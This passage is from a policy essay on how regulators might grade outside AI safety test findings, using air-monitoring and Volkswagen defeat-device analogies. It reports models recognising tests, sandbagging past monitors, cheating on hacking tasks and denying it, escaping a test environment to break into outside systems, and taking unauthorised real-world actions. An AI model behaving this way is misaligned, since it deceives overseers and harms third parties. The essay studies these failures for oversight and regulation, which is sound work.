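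The levels work best for grading reassurance. A finding of no problems is only as good as the search behind it, which depends heavily on access and time. A working attack, by contrast, proves the danger even if it comes from a student with a free account, whose access is far below AAL-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that auditors could be highly confident in a bad verdict, but most of its examples are favourable, partly because companies can fix problems before the auditors publish. A regulator that used AALs to grade warnings from outsiders would have to put nearly all of them below the bottom level.

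### Purposes, embedded evaluators and standards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose instead:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessors may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the argument from the results to the claim of safety. To rerun a test they need a nearly identical model and full documentation, down to the exact prompts and scoring rules.
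- Robustness means testing the same claim by a different method, which the assessors choose. They need more hands-on time with the model, and sometimes a version with less safety training.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biologists who help to design a test.

These purposes matter when a regulator counts how many parties agree. An outsider who reruns a developer's test can catch a coding mistake, but may well share the test's blind spots. Agreement between two different methods is better evidence. Supplementation adds no second opinion, because the outsiders are helping to produce the developer's result. The phrase "external experts" in a system card could refer to any of the three.

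Embedded assessment is a newer form of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. This lets them examine things they couldn't see through an API, such as how well a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

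The chief executives of both companies have since committed to embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. That statement matters because outsiders cannot repeat the work and must rely on the report.

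Evaluators still have few formal standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that no prescribed standards exist for the practices it describes. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, an Illinois law requires annual audits, and the AI Evaluator Forum has outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments.

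Most of these schemes grade the evaluator or the evaluator's access. The EU code covers who does the testing, embedded assessment covers what testers can see, and AALs cover both, along with the methods and the time spent. The Forum's purposes are not grades. None of these schemes would help a regulator grade a single outside finding, such as a university's report that a model gave harmful answers to 9% of requests. The EPA's targets come closer because they depend on how well a sensor performs, regardless of who owns it. However, they require an official monitor for comparison, and AI testers usually lack an equivalent.

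### Grading a single finding

If a regulator has no reference to compare a finding against, it can grade the finding by how well other people could check it. The scheme below shows how such grading might work, though no regulator uses it.

| | Lead | Screening | Confirmed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Nobody has repeated it | The tester has repeated it and kept full transcripts | A second party has repeated it or reached the same result by another method | The regulator, or a laboratory it appoints, has repeated it |
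| Disclosed conditions | Model name and date | Also the product, prompts, main settings and number of attempts | Also all other settings, the computing budget and every run, published or not | As for "confirmed", and the developer has had a chance to reply |
| Grader | Unchecked | A person has read the flagged answers | Experts have also read a sample of the answers that the grader passed | Experts have done this without knowing which side ran the test |
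| Sample size, for rates | Any | Large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation | Large enough to estimate the rate usefully | The whole 95% interval is above the legal limit |
| Access | Any | The product or model that the claim is about | Also internal access, if the claim is that something is safe | As for "confirmed" |
| Permitted uses | Ask the developer to explain; look for similar reports | Warn users; demand records; inspect or retest | Order a fix or further tests | Fine the developer; withdraw the product |
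| Example | METR and Redwood's explanation of the OpenAI agents' behaviour | Cisco's attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast | GLM-5.2 attempts hacking tasks without refusing | None of these three |

A finding gets its lowest grade from any row, because strength in one row can't make up for a failure in another. For example, asking GPT-5.4 thousands more questions under SecEval's five-token limit would only have made its score more precise, and the score would still have been wrong.

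Sample size matters only for rates, and most of all for claims of safety. If a tester sends *n* independent requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A clean result on 30 requests, the size of CAISI's refusal test, is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, using a 95% upper limit. The limit falls to 1% with 300 requests and 0.1% with 3,000.

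The finding about GLM-5.2 gets the highest grade of the three examples. CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks and SaferAI's separate ones gave the same result, anyone can download the model and check, and a refusal is easy to recognise in a transcript. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could still be about 26%, but the result is enough to show that the model usually complies. The grade depends on the assumption that SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's, had no openly malicious framing.

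CAISI's other refusal result, on the 30 openly malicious requests, deserves a lower grade because the requests are private, so nobody else can repeat the test, and because the graders' accuracy is unknown. It is a screening result at best, and a government institute's name on the report should not raise the grade.

Cisco's 88.30% success rate for multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast is only a screening result until someone else repeats the test, and xAI can change the model behind the API before then. It is still a good reason for a regulator to demand xAI's own figures or run its own test. Any public warning would have to mention that Cisco ran the test with reasoning off, which roughly doubled the rate.

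METR and Redwood had the closest access, but parts of their work earn the lowest grade. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The break-in is not in doubt, but the explanation of the agents' behaviour is only a lead where it rests on analysis that no person has checked.

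### Louisiana's law on community air data

One objection to tiers is that an industry or a government can use them to silence outsiders. Louisiana's Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act of 2024 is a good test of this. Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*, print the full text as lawyers for groups that are challenging it. Its main provisions are:

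- Community groups that monitor the air in order to allege a violation must use methods that meet federal regulatory standards.
- The equipment and analysis must follow the latest EPA-approved methods, and groups may not use proprietary equipment.
- "Any release or communication" of the data must explain its context and uncertainties.
- Community data alone can never prove that a plant broke the rules, even if the group followed every requirement.
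- Neither the state's environment department nor "any person" may use data that fall short of the Act to allege a violation.

The Act does not cover monitoring by the companies that own the plants. Bookbinder and colleagues argue that a group that violates the Act faces the state's general environmental penalties of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million if the violation is deliberate.

Compliance is also expensive. Legal Newsline reports that Public Citizen, a campaign group whose lawyers are among those bringing the case, puts the price of a particle monitor that satisfies the Act at $58,691. That is about 200 times the $289 that community groups typically spend.

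The state's reasons have some merit. The Act's stated purpose is to give the public accurate information. In court, the state describes the Act as a rule of evidence that limits only what the department may use in its own enforcement cases, and says residents remain free to collect and publish data. *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues, 2025) quotes the state's comparison of the Act to the rule against hearsay, which keeps unreliable testimony out of trials. The EPA makes a similar distinction, and a sensor that reads five times too low in dust would be a poor basis for a fine. The Act also lets the department use community data to review compliance and look for sources of pollution, which resembles a middle tier.

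Six community groups sued in federal court in May 2025, arguing that the Act violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government. They also argue that it conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA act on any available information and lets citizens sue polluters. Their lawyers point out that this Act singles out community groups, while the hearsay rule binds everyone in court. The text seems to support their case on at least one point, since the requirement to explain "any release or communication" has no exception for data published outside an enforcement case.

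By the end of October 2025, both sides had filed arguments on whether the judge should dismiss the case or decide it without a trial. The restrictions were still in effect in September 2026, according to SEJ's *America’s Air Monitors Are Disappearing* (2026).

The Act has already discouraged some monitoring. *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) describes Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks and stopped taking air samples after the Act passed. Official data often can't replace such samples. Ten of the state's 25 largest industrial air polluters have no public monitor within five miles, and the state does not monitor the three chemicals that account for most of the cancer risk in its industrial corridor.

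Events in West Virginia suggest that reliability was not the industry's only concern. Alexander (2026) reports in *America's air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* that legislators there offered a version of a similar bill that let regulators consider community data if it met the sensor manufacturer's requirements. Industry refused to support it, and an official at the chemical company Chemours wrote that it "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent". Someone who only wanted to keep weak data out of penalty cases would have had little reason to object. Kentucky's law limits how regulators use community data but, unlike Louisiana's, does not try to stop people sharing it, according to Truthout's *Environmental Justice Groups Sue Over Louisiana Law Censoring Air Pollution Data*.

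The objection is right about Louisiana, but it applies mostly to how the state wrote its law. A tier system for AI findings could avoid the same faults. It should restrict what a regulator may do with a finding, but never what a researcher may publish. Even the lowest grade should lead to some action, at least a letter that the developer has to answer. Developers' own results should be graded the same way, whereas Louisiana exempts the plants' monitoring.

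Anyone can put an air sensor in their own garden, but an AI developer decides who gets internal access to its model. If the higher grades always required that access, a developer could keep a damaging finding at a low grade by refusing it. The scheme above therefore requires internal access only for claims that something is safe, which usually come from the developer.

Cost could shut outsiders out just as effectively. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000, far more than most universities could spend on checking one result. If a screening result points to a serious danger, the regulator should pay for the second test or make the developer pay, since the outsider has already done the screening without being asked.

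## When the official result is the one in error

Air agencies adjust readings from cheap sensors towards those of official monitors because the monitors are usually more accurate. A grading scheme that allows fines only for results the regulator has repeated similarly assumes that official testing is more accurate. That assumption was wrong for years in the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, and a university team with a small budget got the right result.

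### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The EPA has to certify a car model before anyone can sell it in the United States. In the certification test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed sequence of speeds, while instruments measure pollutants in the exhaust. These include nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The limit for the diesel cars in question was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre.

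The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to find out how European diesels sold in America performed on real roads. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), they put a portable exhaust analyser in three cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

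The two Volkswagens also went through the standard test in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. The NOx results were:

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the mountains (about 10 times) |

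Per kilometre, the Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers.

The obvious innocent explanations did not fit the evidence. A scan of the cars' computers found no fault codes. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than cold ones. The team had also run the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's own system while the Passat was on the rollers. This form of collocation should have exposed any fault big enough to multiply a reading by 15. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which also made the analyser and ordinary traffic unlikely causes.

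Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. The result depended on the choice of roads. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, the Passat's emissions averaged about six times the limit, but they fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so the car would have passed a road test that used only those stretches.

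It took another 16 months to settle the matter. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the cars' software. CARB retested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road in 2015 and found that the update had helped only a little. Its engineers then drove one part of the standard laboratory sequence repeatedly, and NOx emissions rose as the test went on. None of the company's explanations accounted for this, and the EPA and CARB would not certify its 2016 diesels without a better one. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices", according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

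The defeat device was software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers is easy to detect because its wheels turn while its steering wheel hardly moves. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

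### Why the outsiders were right

The laboratory's readings were accurate. The Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre on the rollers, and repeated runs agreed closely. But the certification test measured the wrong thing, because regulators cared about emissions on the road and the software had made test emissions a poor guide to them. More tests of the same kind would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer. The EPA's laboratory spot checks of a few dozen vehicles a year had found nothing.

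The university team got the right answer because it measured the cars in conditions the software was not designed to recognise, and it didn't need better instruments than the laboratory's to do so. A formula fitted to convert road readings into laboratory readings would have divided the Jetta's result by 30 or more and hidden the excess.

Still, the study alone did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Its results from three cars gave the regulators good reason to demand an explanation and run their own tests, but could not justify much more. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, credits CARB with having "carried the torch" after the university's investigation.

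An official test can also mislead without fraud. ICCT (2015) describes a wider gap between official approval results and emissions on the road. It distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal device from legal loopholes that let manufacturers comply with the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Training an AI model on questions similar to those in a public benchmark is probably more like using a loophole than installing the device.

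### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's software needed only a few sensor readings to detect a test. A language model can find clues in anything the tester sends it, such as an invented company, a secret file placed where it is easy to find, or the wording of a well-known benchmark. Test recognition, which developers usually call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently.

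The problem affects more than one developer. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), lists among the card's main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

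OpenAI had already listed evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results for the earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI added this warning six days after it first published the card.

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it acts on that recognition. OpenAI therefore distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming" in a model's written reasoning. In metagaming, the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. In oversight gaming, it also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Counting every case of recognition would exaggerate the bias. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and OpenAI's measure misses those cases. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra often recognised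 tests without writing so.

Models may also be able to hide what they can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors catching it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding is evidence that it can do this, but not that it tends to.

A simple model shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the test requests and never gives a harmful answer when it does. If recognition has nothing to do with how dangerous a request is, then:

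measured harm rate = harm rate in ordinary use × (1 − *r*)

In the earlier example, the developer measured a rate of 2% and the university measured 9%. If the model took the university's requests for ordinary use, it would have to recognise 78% (1 − 2/9) of the developer's requests as tests for recognition to explain the whole gap. A regulator can compare this figure with how often the model mentions a test in the developer's transcripts. If it does so in only 5% of them, recognition is probably not the main cause, unless the model usually doesn't say when it recognises a test.

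### How AI differs from the Volkswagen case

Volkswagen installed its device deliberately, but AI models could plausibly learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. They learn from text that discusses AI tests, and much of their later training takes place in artificial settings that resemble tests. Unintended test recognition is harder to investigate because there is no separate piece of software to find, and a developer may truthfully deny having rigged a test even though its result is wrong.

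Models can also recognise independent tests. The West Virginia team had an advantage because it tested cars outside the laboratory. A university that runs a well-known benchmark through the API is, in effect, still testing in the laboratory, and a model may recognise its test more easily than a developer's private one. If both tests produce a low harm rate, their agreement is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

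One way to test a model under more realistic conditions is to replay real work. OpenAI did this in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks should look less like a test than invented ones, but this was still a simulation run by the developer.

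Testers can also work covertly through ordinary accounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did this in spring 2026 and obtained harmful output from four leading chatbots despite their safeguards, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The company can't prepare for a covert test, and the model's input looks like it comes from an ordinary customer.

CARB's altered laboratory test suggests a third method. A tester could send the same requests twice, once in the usual test format and once as part of what looks like ordinary work. If the harm rate is much higher for the second version, the format of the official test is probably affecting the result. An outsider could do this with an ordinary account.

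### Models that cheat on tests

A model can also spoil a test by cheating, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined hacking tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. It counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or fell outside the scope of the task. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the test software for the answer.

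All five models cheated in some of their runs. With 475 runs per model, the rates were as follows, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real if the runs were independent. The three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI treats all the rates as minimums because the language model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some cases.

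When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but it can't rule this out.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so an official result may also overstate the risk. Official testers may well be better placed to catch cheating, because checking transcripts takes time and staff. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's independent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

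### Plain mistakes in official tests

Some official results are wrong because of ordinary mistakes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, the test of medical answers, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days.

Britain's AISI disclosed three set-up errors in the second half of 2026. A mistake made one hacking task in its cheating study impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had given up, its failure could have looked like a lack of ability.

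The second error was discovered in late July, when AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its limits. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The faulty prompts don't fully explain this, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, so the open access was a misjudgement rather than a set-up error.

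This incident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Of the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, nine (21%) were among the ten in the incident. But one agent left public messages, accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and the usual formula for the standard error does not apply. AISI also cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

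The third error affected a more prominent result. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error gave them more starting access than intended.

The extra access could only have made the task easier, so the result is weaker evidence that either model could break into such a network from the intended starting point. It affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less, because that model failed every time. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failure is even more convincing. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which seems reasonable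 for a warning.

Contractors can also introduce errors. Irregular builds fake networks where developers' models can practise hacking safely. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, some of the networks Irregular used to test models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others were connected to the real internet by mistake. The main concern was the danger to real companies, but such a mistake also affects the measurement, because a model that can reach the internet may look up a solution, as GPT-5 did on some of CAISI's hacking puzzles. A score from that network no longer measures what the model can do in isolation.

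Regulators should be careful not to punish testers for admitting mistakes. AISI's errors are public because it looked for them and published what it found. A tester that has never published a correction may be unusually careful, or it may not have looked for errors.

### Signs that an outside result deserves more weight

An official result is still a sensible starting point when the official tester had better access and more time. Several signs should make a regulator doubt it:

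- The outside test is harder to recognise. Real tasks, ordinary accounts and a lack of advance notice all help. This matters most when the official result is reassuring and depends on the model behaving well.
- The outside test is closer to the use that worries the regulator, such as a stranger's use of the public product. For what a thief could do with a stolen copy, a version without safeguards is the better one to test.
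- The outsider can reproduce the official figure under official conditions. The Volkswagens passed in CARB's laboratory, and CAISI matched one of DeepSeek's scores before it disputed the company's overall picture. When a tester can get both figures, a difference in conditions is a more likely explanation than a faulty instrument.
- The outsider's method gives a normal result where it should. The BMW served this purpose on the road, and a model with known behaviour can do the same in an AI test.
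- The company's explanations fail when someone tests them. A developer may say that a gap comes from an old version or a faulty filter. The regulator should ask how far the gap ought to shrink after the fix, and then measure it again.
- The official tester has skipped basic checks, such as reading transcripts or confirming that the tasks can be solved. Missing checks matter more than a government's or a company's name on the report.

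The first sign alone would justify a retest if the possible harm is serious. Until the retest is done, the other signs help the regulator judge whether the outsider is likely to be right. The retest should use the outsider's conditions as well as the official ones, and the developer should not know when it will happen. If the gap appears only under the outsider's conditions, the regulator can change one feature of those conditions at a time, as CARB's engineers did, until it finds the one that causes the gap.

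## Interests and selective reporting among evaluators

Outside testers can catch official mistakes, but they can also have reasons to prefer one result over another. These interests mostly affect ordinary choices, such as which requests to send, what to count as harm and whether to publish at all, and probably seldom lead testers to invent results.

### Three kinds of independence

People may call an evaluator independent because the developer doesn't pay it, because the developer doesn't control its access, or because the developer has no say in what it publishes. An evaluator can easily have one of these without the others. In November 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, checking how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the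 terms:

- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

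So Transluce is mostly independent in its funding, dependent for access, and partly independent in what it publishes. The redaction clause looks broad, since most of what an evaluator sees inside a company is non-public. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only for a limited time, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The signatories include the heads of several evaluation groups, which stand to get more work if every developer embeds evaluators, as the letter urges.

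When a developer limits access to its model, this can bias test results even if the developer never interferes with the findings, because shallow tests find fewer problems. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside researchers often share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and can't run thorough tests before release.

### Which way each evaluator's interests push

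| Evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who decides what to publish | Likely push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm | Its customers | Often nobody, if it tests the public product | The firm | Towards danger |
| Campaign group | Donors | Often nobody | The group | Towards danger |
| University team | Universities and grant-makers | Often nobody | The team, then journals | Towards striking results |
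| Evaluator inside a developer | The developer or donors | The developer | The evaluator, within its contract | Towards reassurance |
| Government body | Taxpayers | The developer, unless the model is open-weight | The government | Towards harshness on foreign rivals |

A security firm that sells defences, such as Cisco, benefits when AI models look easy to attack, but it probably doesn't care much which model looks worst. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of the overall level of Cisco's attack success rates than of its ranking of the models. A firm's ranking would deserve more suspicion if the firm had a large contract with one of the developers it ranked.

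Campaign groups want rules or changes in company behaviour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) takes no money from technology companies, and CCDH (2022) argued that a watchdog can't do its job honestly if the industry pays its salaries. But CCDH (2023) also said it wants to raise the economic and reputational costs for platforms that spread hate and disinformation, and alarming results serve this goal better than reassuring ones. Campaigners sometimes report good news too. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website, reported that a rerun of an older social media study by CCDH was finding some improvements, including more banned hashtags.

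Academics need publications, and a paper showing that a famous model fails is usually easier to publish than one showing that it works as advertised. A paper that carefully repeats someone else's test is even harder to publish, which may help explain why most scores have no second result to compare them with.

Evaluators that a developer pays or admits have an incentive to soften their findings, because they might not be invited back after a harsh report. OpenAI admitted Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

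Fear of losing access doesn't always stop evaluators from criticising developers. In December, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

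Government bodies have national interests, so an American agency might want to find that Chinese models are unsafe and far behind. But CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, and it later agreed with Z.ai about GLM-5.2's lead in coding, which would be hard to explain by national interest alone.

CAISI tests American companies' models by agreement with them, and Tech Policy Press argues that this testing, however rigorous, is not independent of industry influence. Outsiders may not be able to check whether it is. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the US government's framework for testing frontier models keeps its criteria, evaluators and the reasoning behind its results secret. After Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they uncovered very little.

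A regulator can use an evaluator's interests to judge how surprising a result is, though having an interest doesn't make the result wrong. If a security firm finds that a model is hard to attack, or a developer reports a serious failure in its own product, self-interest can't easily explain the finding, so it deserves more weight.

### Twenty tests of a safe system

Selective publication can mislead a regulator even if every tester is honest. Suppose 20 teams independently test a safe system, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is:

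1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Suppose 20 teams independently test a safe AI system, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a problem. If teams publish only when they find a problem, the public will probably read that the system is dangerous and never hear about the 19 or so tests that found nothing.

An alarm is much weaker evidence of danger if the regulator doesn't know how many teams ran tests. Suppose each team would detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe system 5% of the time. If the regulator picks one team beforehand, an alarm from that team is 16 times as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one. But if 20 teams run tests, at least one alarm is only about 1.6 times as likely with a dangerous system (almost 100% against 64%).

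Several alarms are much harder to dismiss. With a safe system, four or more of the 20 teams would raise one only about 1.6% of the time. A single team can also repeat its test with fresh requests. If the alarm was due to chance, there is only a 5% chance that it will recur. (If a bad grader caused it, it will probably recur every time.)

Developers can also benefit from selective reporting. If a system is dangerous and each of 20 internal tests independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. A single clean result from a developer is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also discloses how many tests it ran.

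In practice, evaluation teams are not fully independent, because they often use the same benchmarks and graders. This makes it less likely that any team will raise a false alarm about a safe system, but more likely that several will do so at once. Matching results from four teams that used the same faulty grader amount to one finding.

### The "Killer Apps" report

In March 2026, CCDH published "Killer Apps", a study with CNN of whether chatbots help people plan violence. The study is a hard case for a regulator because CCDH has an open agenda, but the result would be serious even if it were only partly right.

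The researchers tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they posed as 13-year-old boys. About 75% of the responses gave "actionable assistance", and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity assisted in all its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

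CCDH wrote the prompts and decided what counted as assistance. Some of the help, such as the maps of a high school campus that ChatGPT provided, would be harmless in another context. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that the prompts contained clues to the user's intentions, such as racist or antisemitic language. So the study measured how often chatbots help someone who has shown signs of planning violence, not how much the help would add to an attacker's abilities, which many developers' tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to measure.

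CCDH's interests can't easily explain why the chatbots differed so much. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, while the other nine averaged about 5% if each chatbot gave the same number of responses. Claude's result, like the BMW's in the Volkswagen study, shows that a product could do well on the test. But the 18 scenarios may not be typical, so the 75% figure is not an estimate of how often chatbots help real attackers.

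Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The small number of scenarios is a weakness, but the worst performers still do badly after allowing for it. In the most pessimistic case, all of a chatbot's responses within a scenario would have the same outcome, leaving only 18 independent observations, one per scenario. A score of 75% would then have a 95% interval of about 55% to 95%. Perplexity scored 100%, and its true rate on scenarios like these would still be at least about 85%.

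Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since the tests. This is a good answer to anyone who quotes the 75% as a current figure. It leaves several other questions open:

- Do the new models do better on the same scenarios? The replies that Engadget reports contain no figures.
- Did the companies fix the general problem, or only the cases that CCDH showed them?
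- Why did the companies' own tests not prevent these failures, and have they changed those tests?

The problem may not have gone away. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office tested chatbots covertly and still got harmful output from ChatGPT, Gemini and others. But it used different methods, so its result can't show whether the rate had fallen.

Developers can give this reply to almost any outside finding, because a careful study takes months and they release new models every few months. If regulators accepted it without evidence, outside tests of closed models would hardly ever count. A regulator could instead ask each company to run the old and new versions on CCDH's scenarios and on a new, unpublished set. If the new version does better only on CCDH's scenarios, the company has probably fixed little else.

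### Evidence from crowds

Crowdsourced testing has different weaknesses, because nobody chooses who takes part. People who test chatbots for fun or report flaws are probably more technical than most users, and bounty hunters look for the flaws that pay best. Even if a regulator knew how many of these testers' attempts failed and could calculate their success rate, that rate would not apply to the public.

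Voting leaderboards are also open to manipulation. Sites like Chatbot Arena turn wins and losses into ratings, and for two models that meet only each other, the gap is:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses)

Suppose two equally good models have split 3,000 votes evenly. If supporters of one add 150 votes for it, its record becomes 1,650 wins and 1,500 losses, which puts it about 17 points ahead. That can be enough to pass a close rival. The site hides the models' names until the user votes, but a determined supporter may recognise a model by its style.

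Developers can also enter several versions and advertise the best score. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the top one will look about 15 points better than it is. The advertised score may also come from a different version than the one released. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation.

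Reports of flaws have another problem, which is that many of them are duplicates. If one person posts a jailbreak online and 500 people report it, the regulator has one finding. Duplicates can still be useful if people found the flaw separately, because they help to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If one group finds 40 distinct flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

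40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

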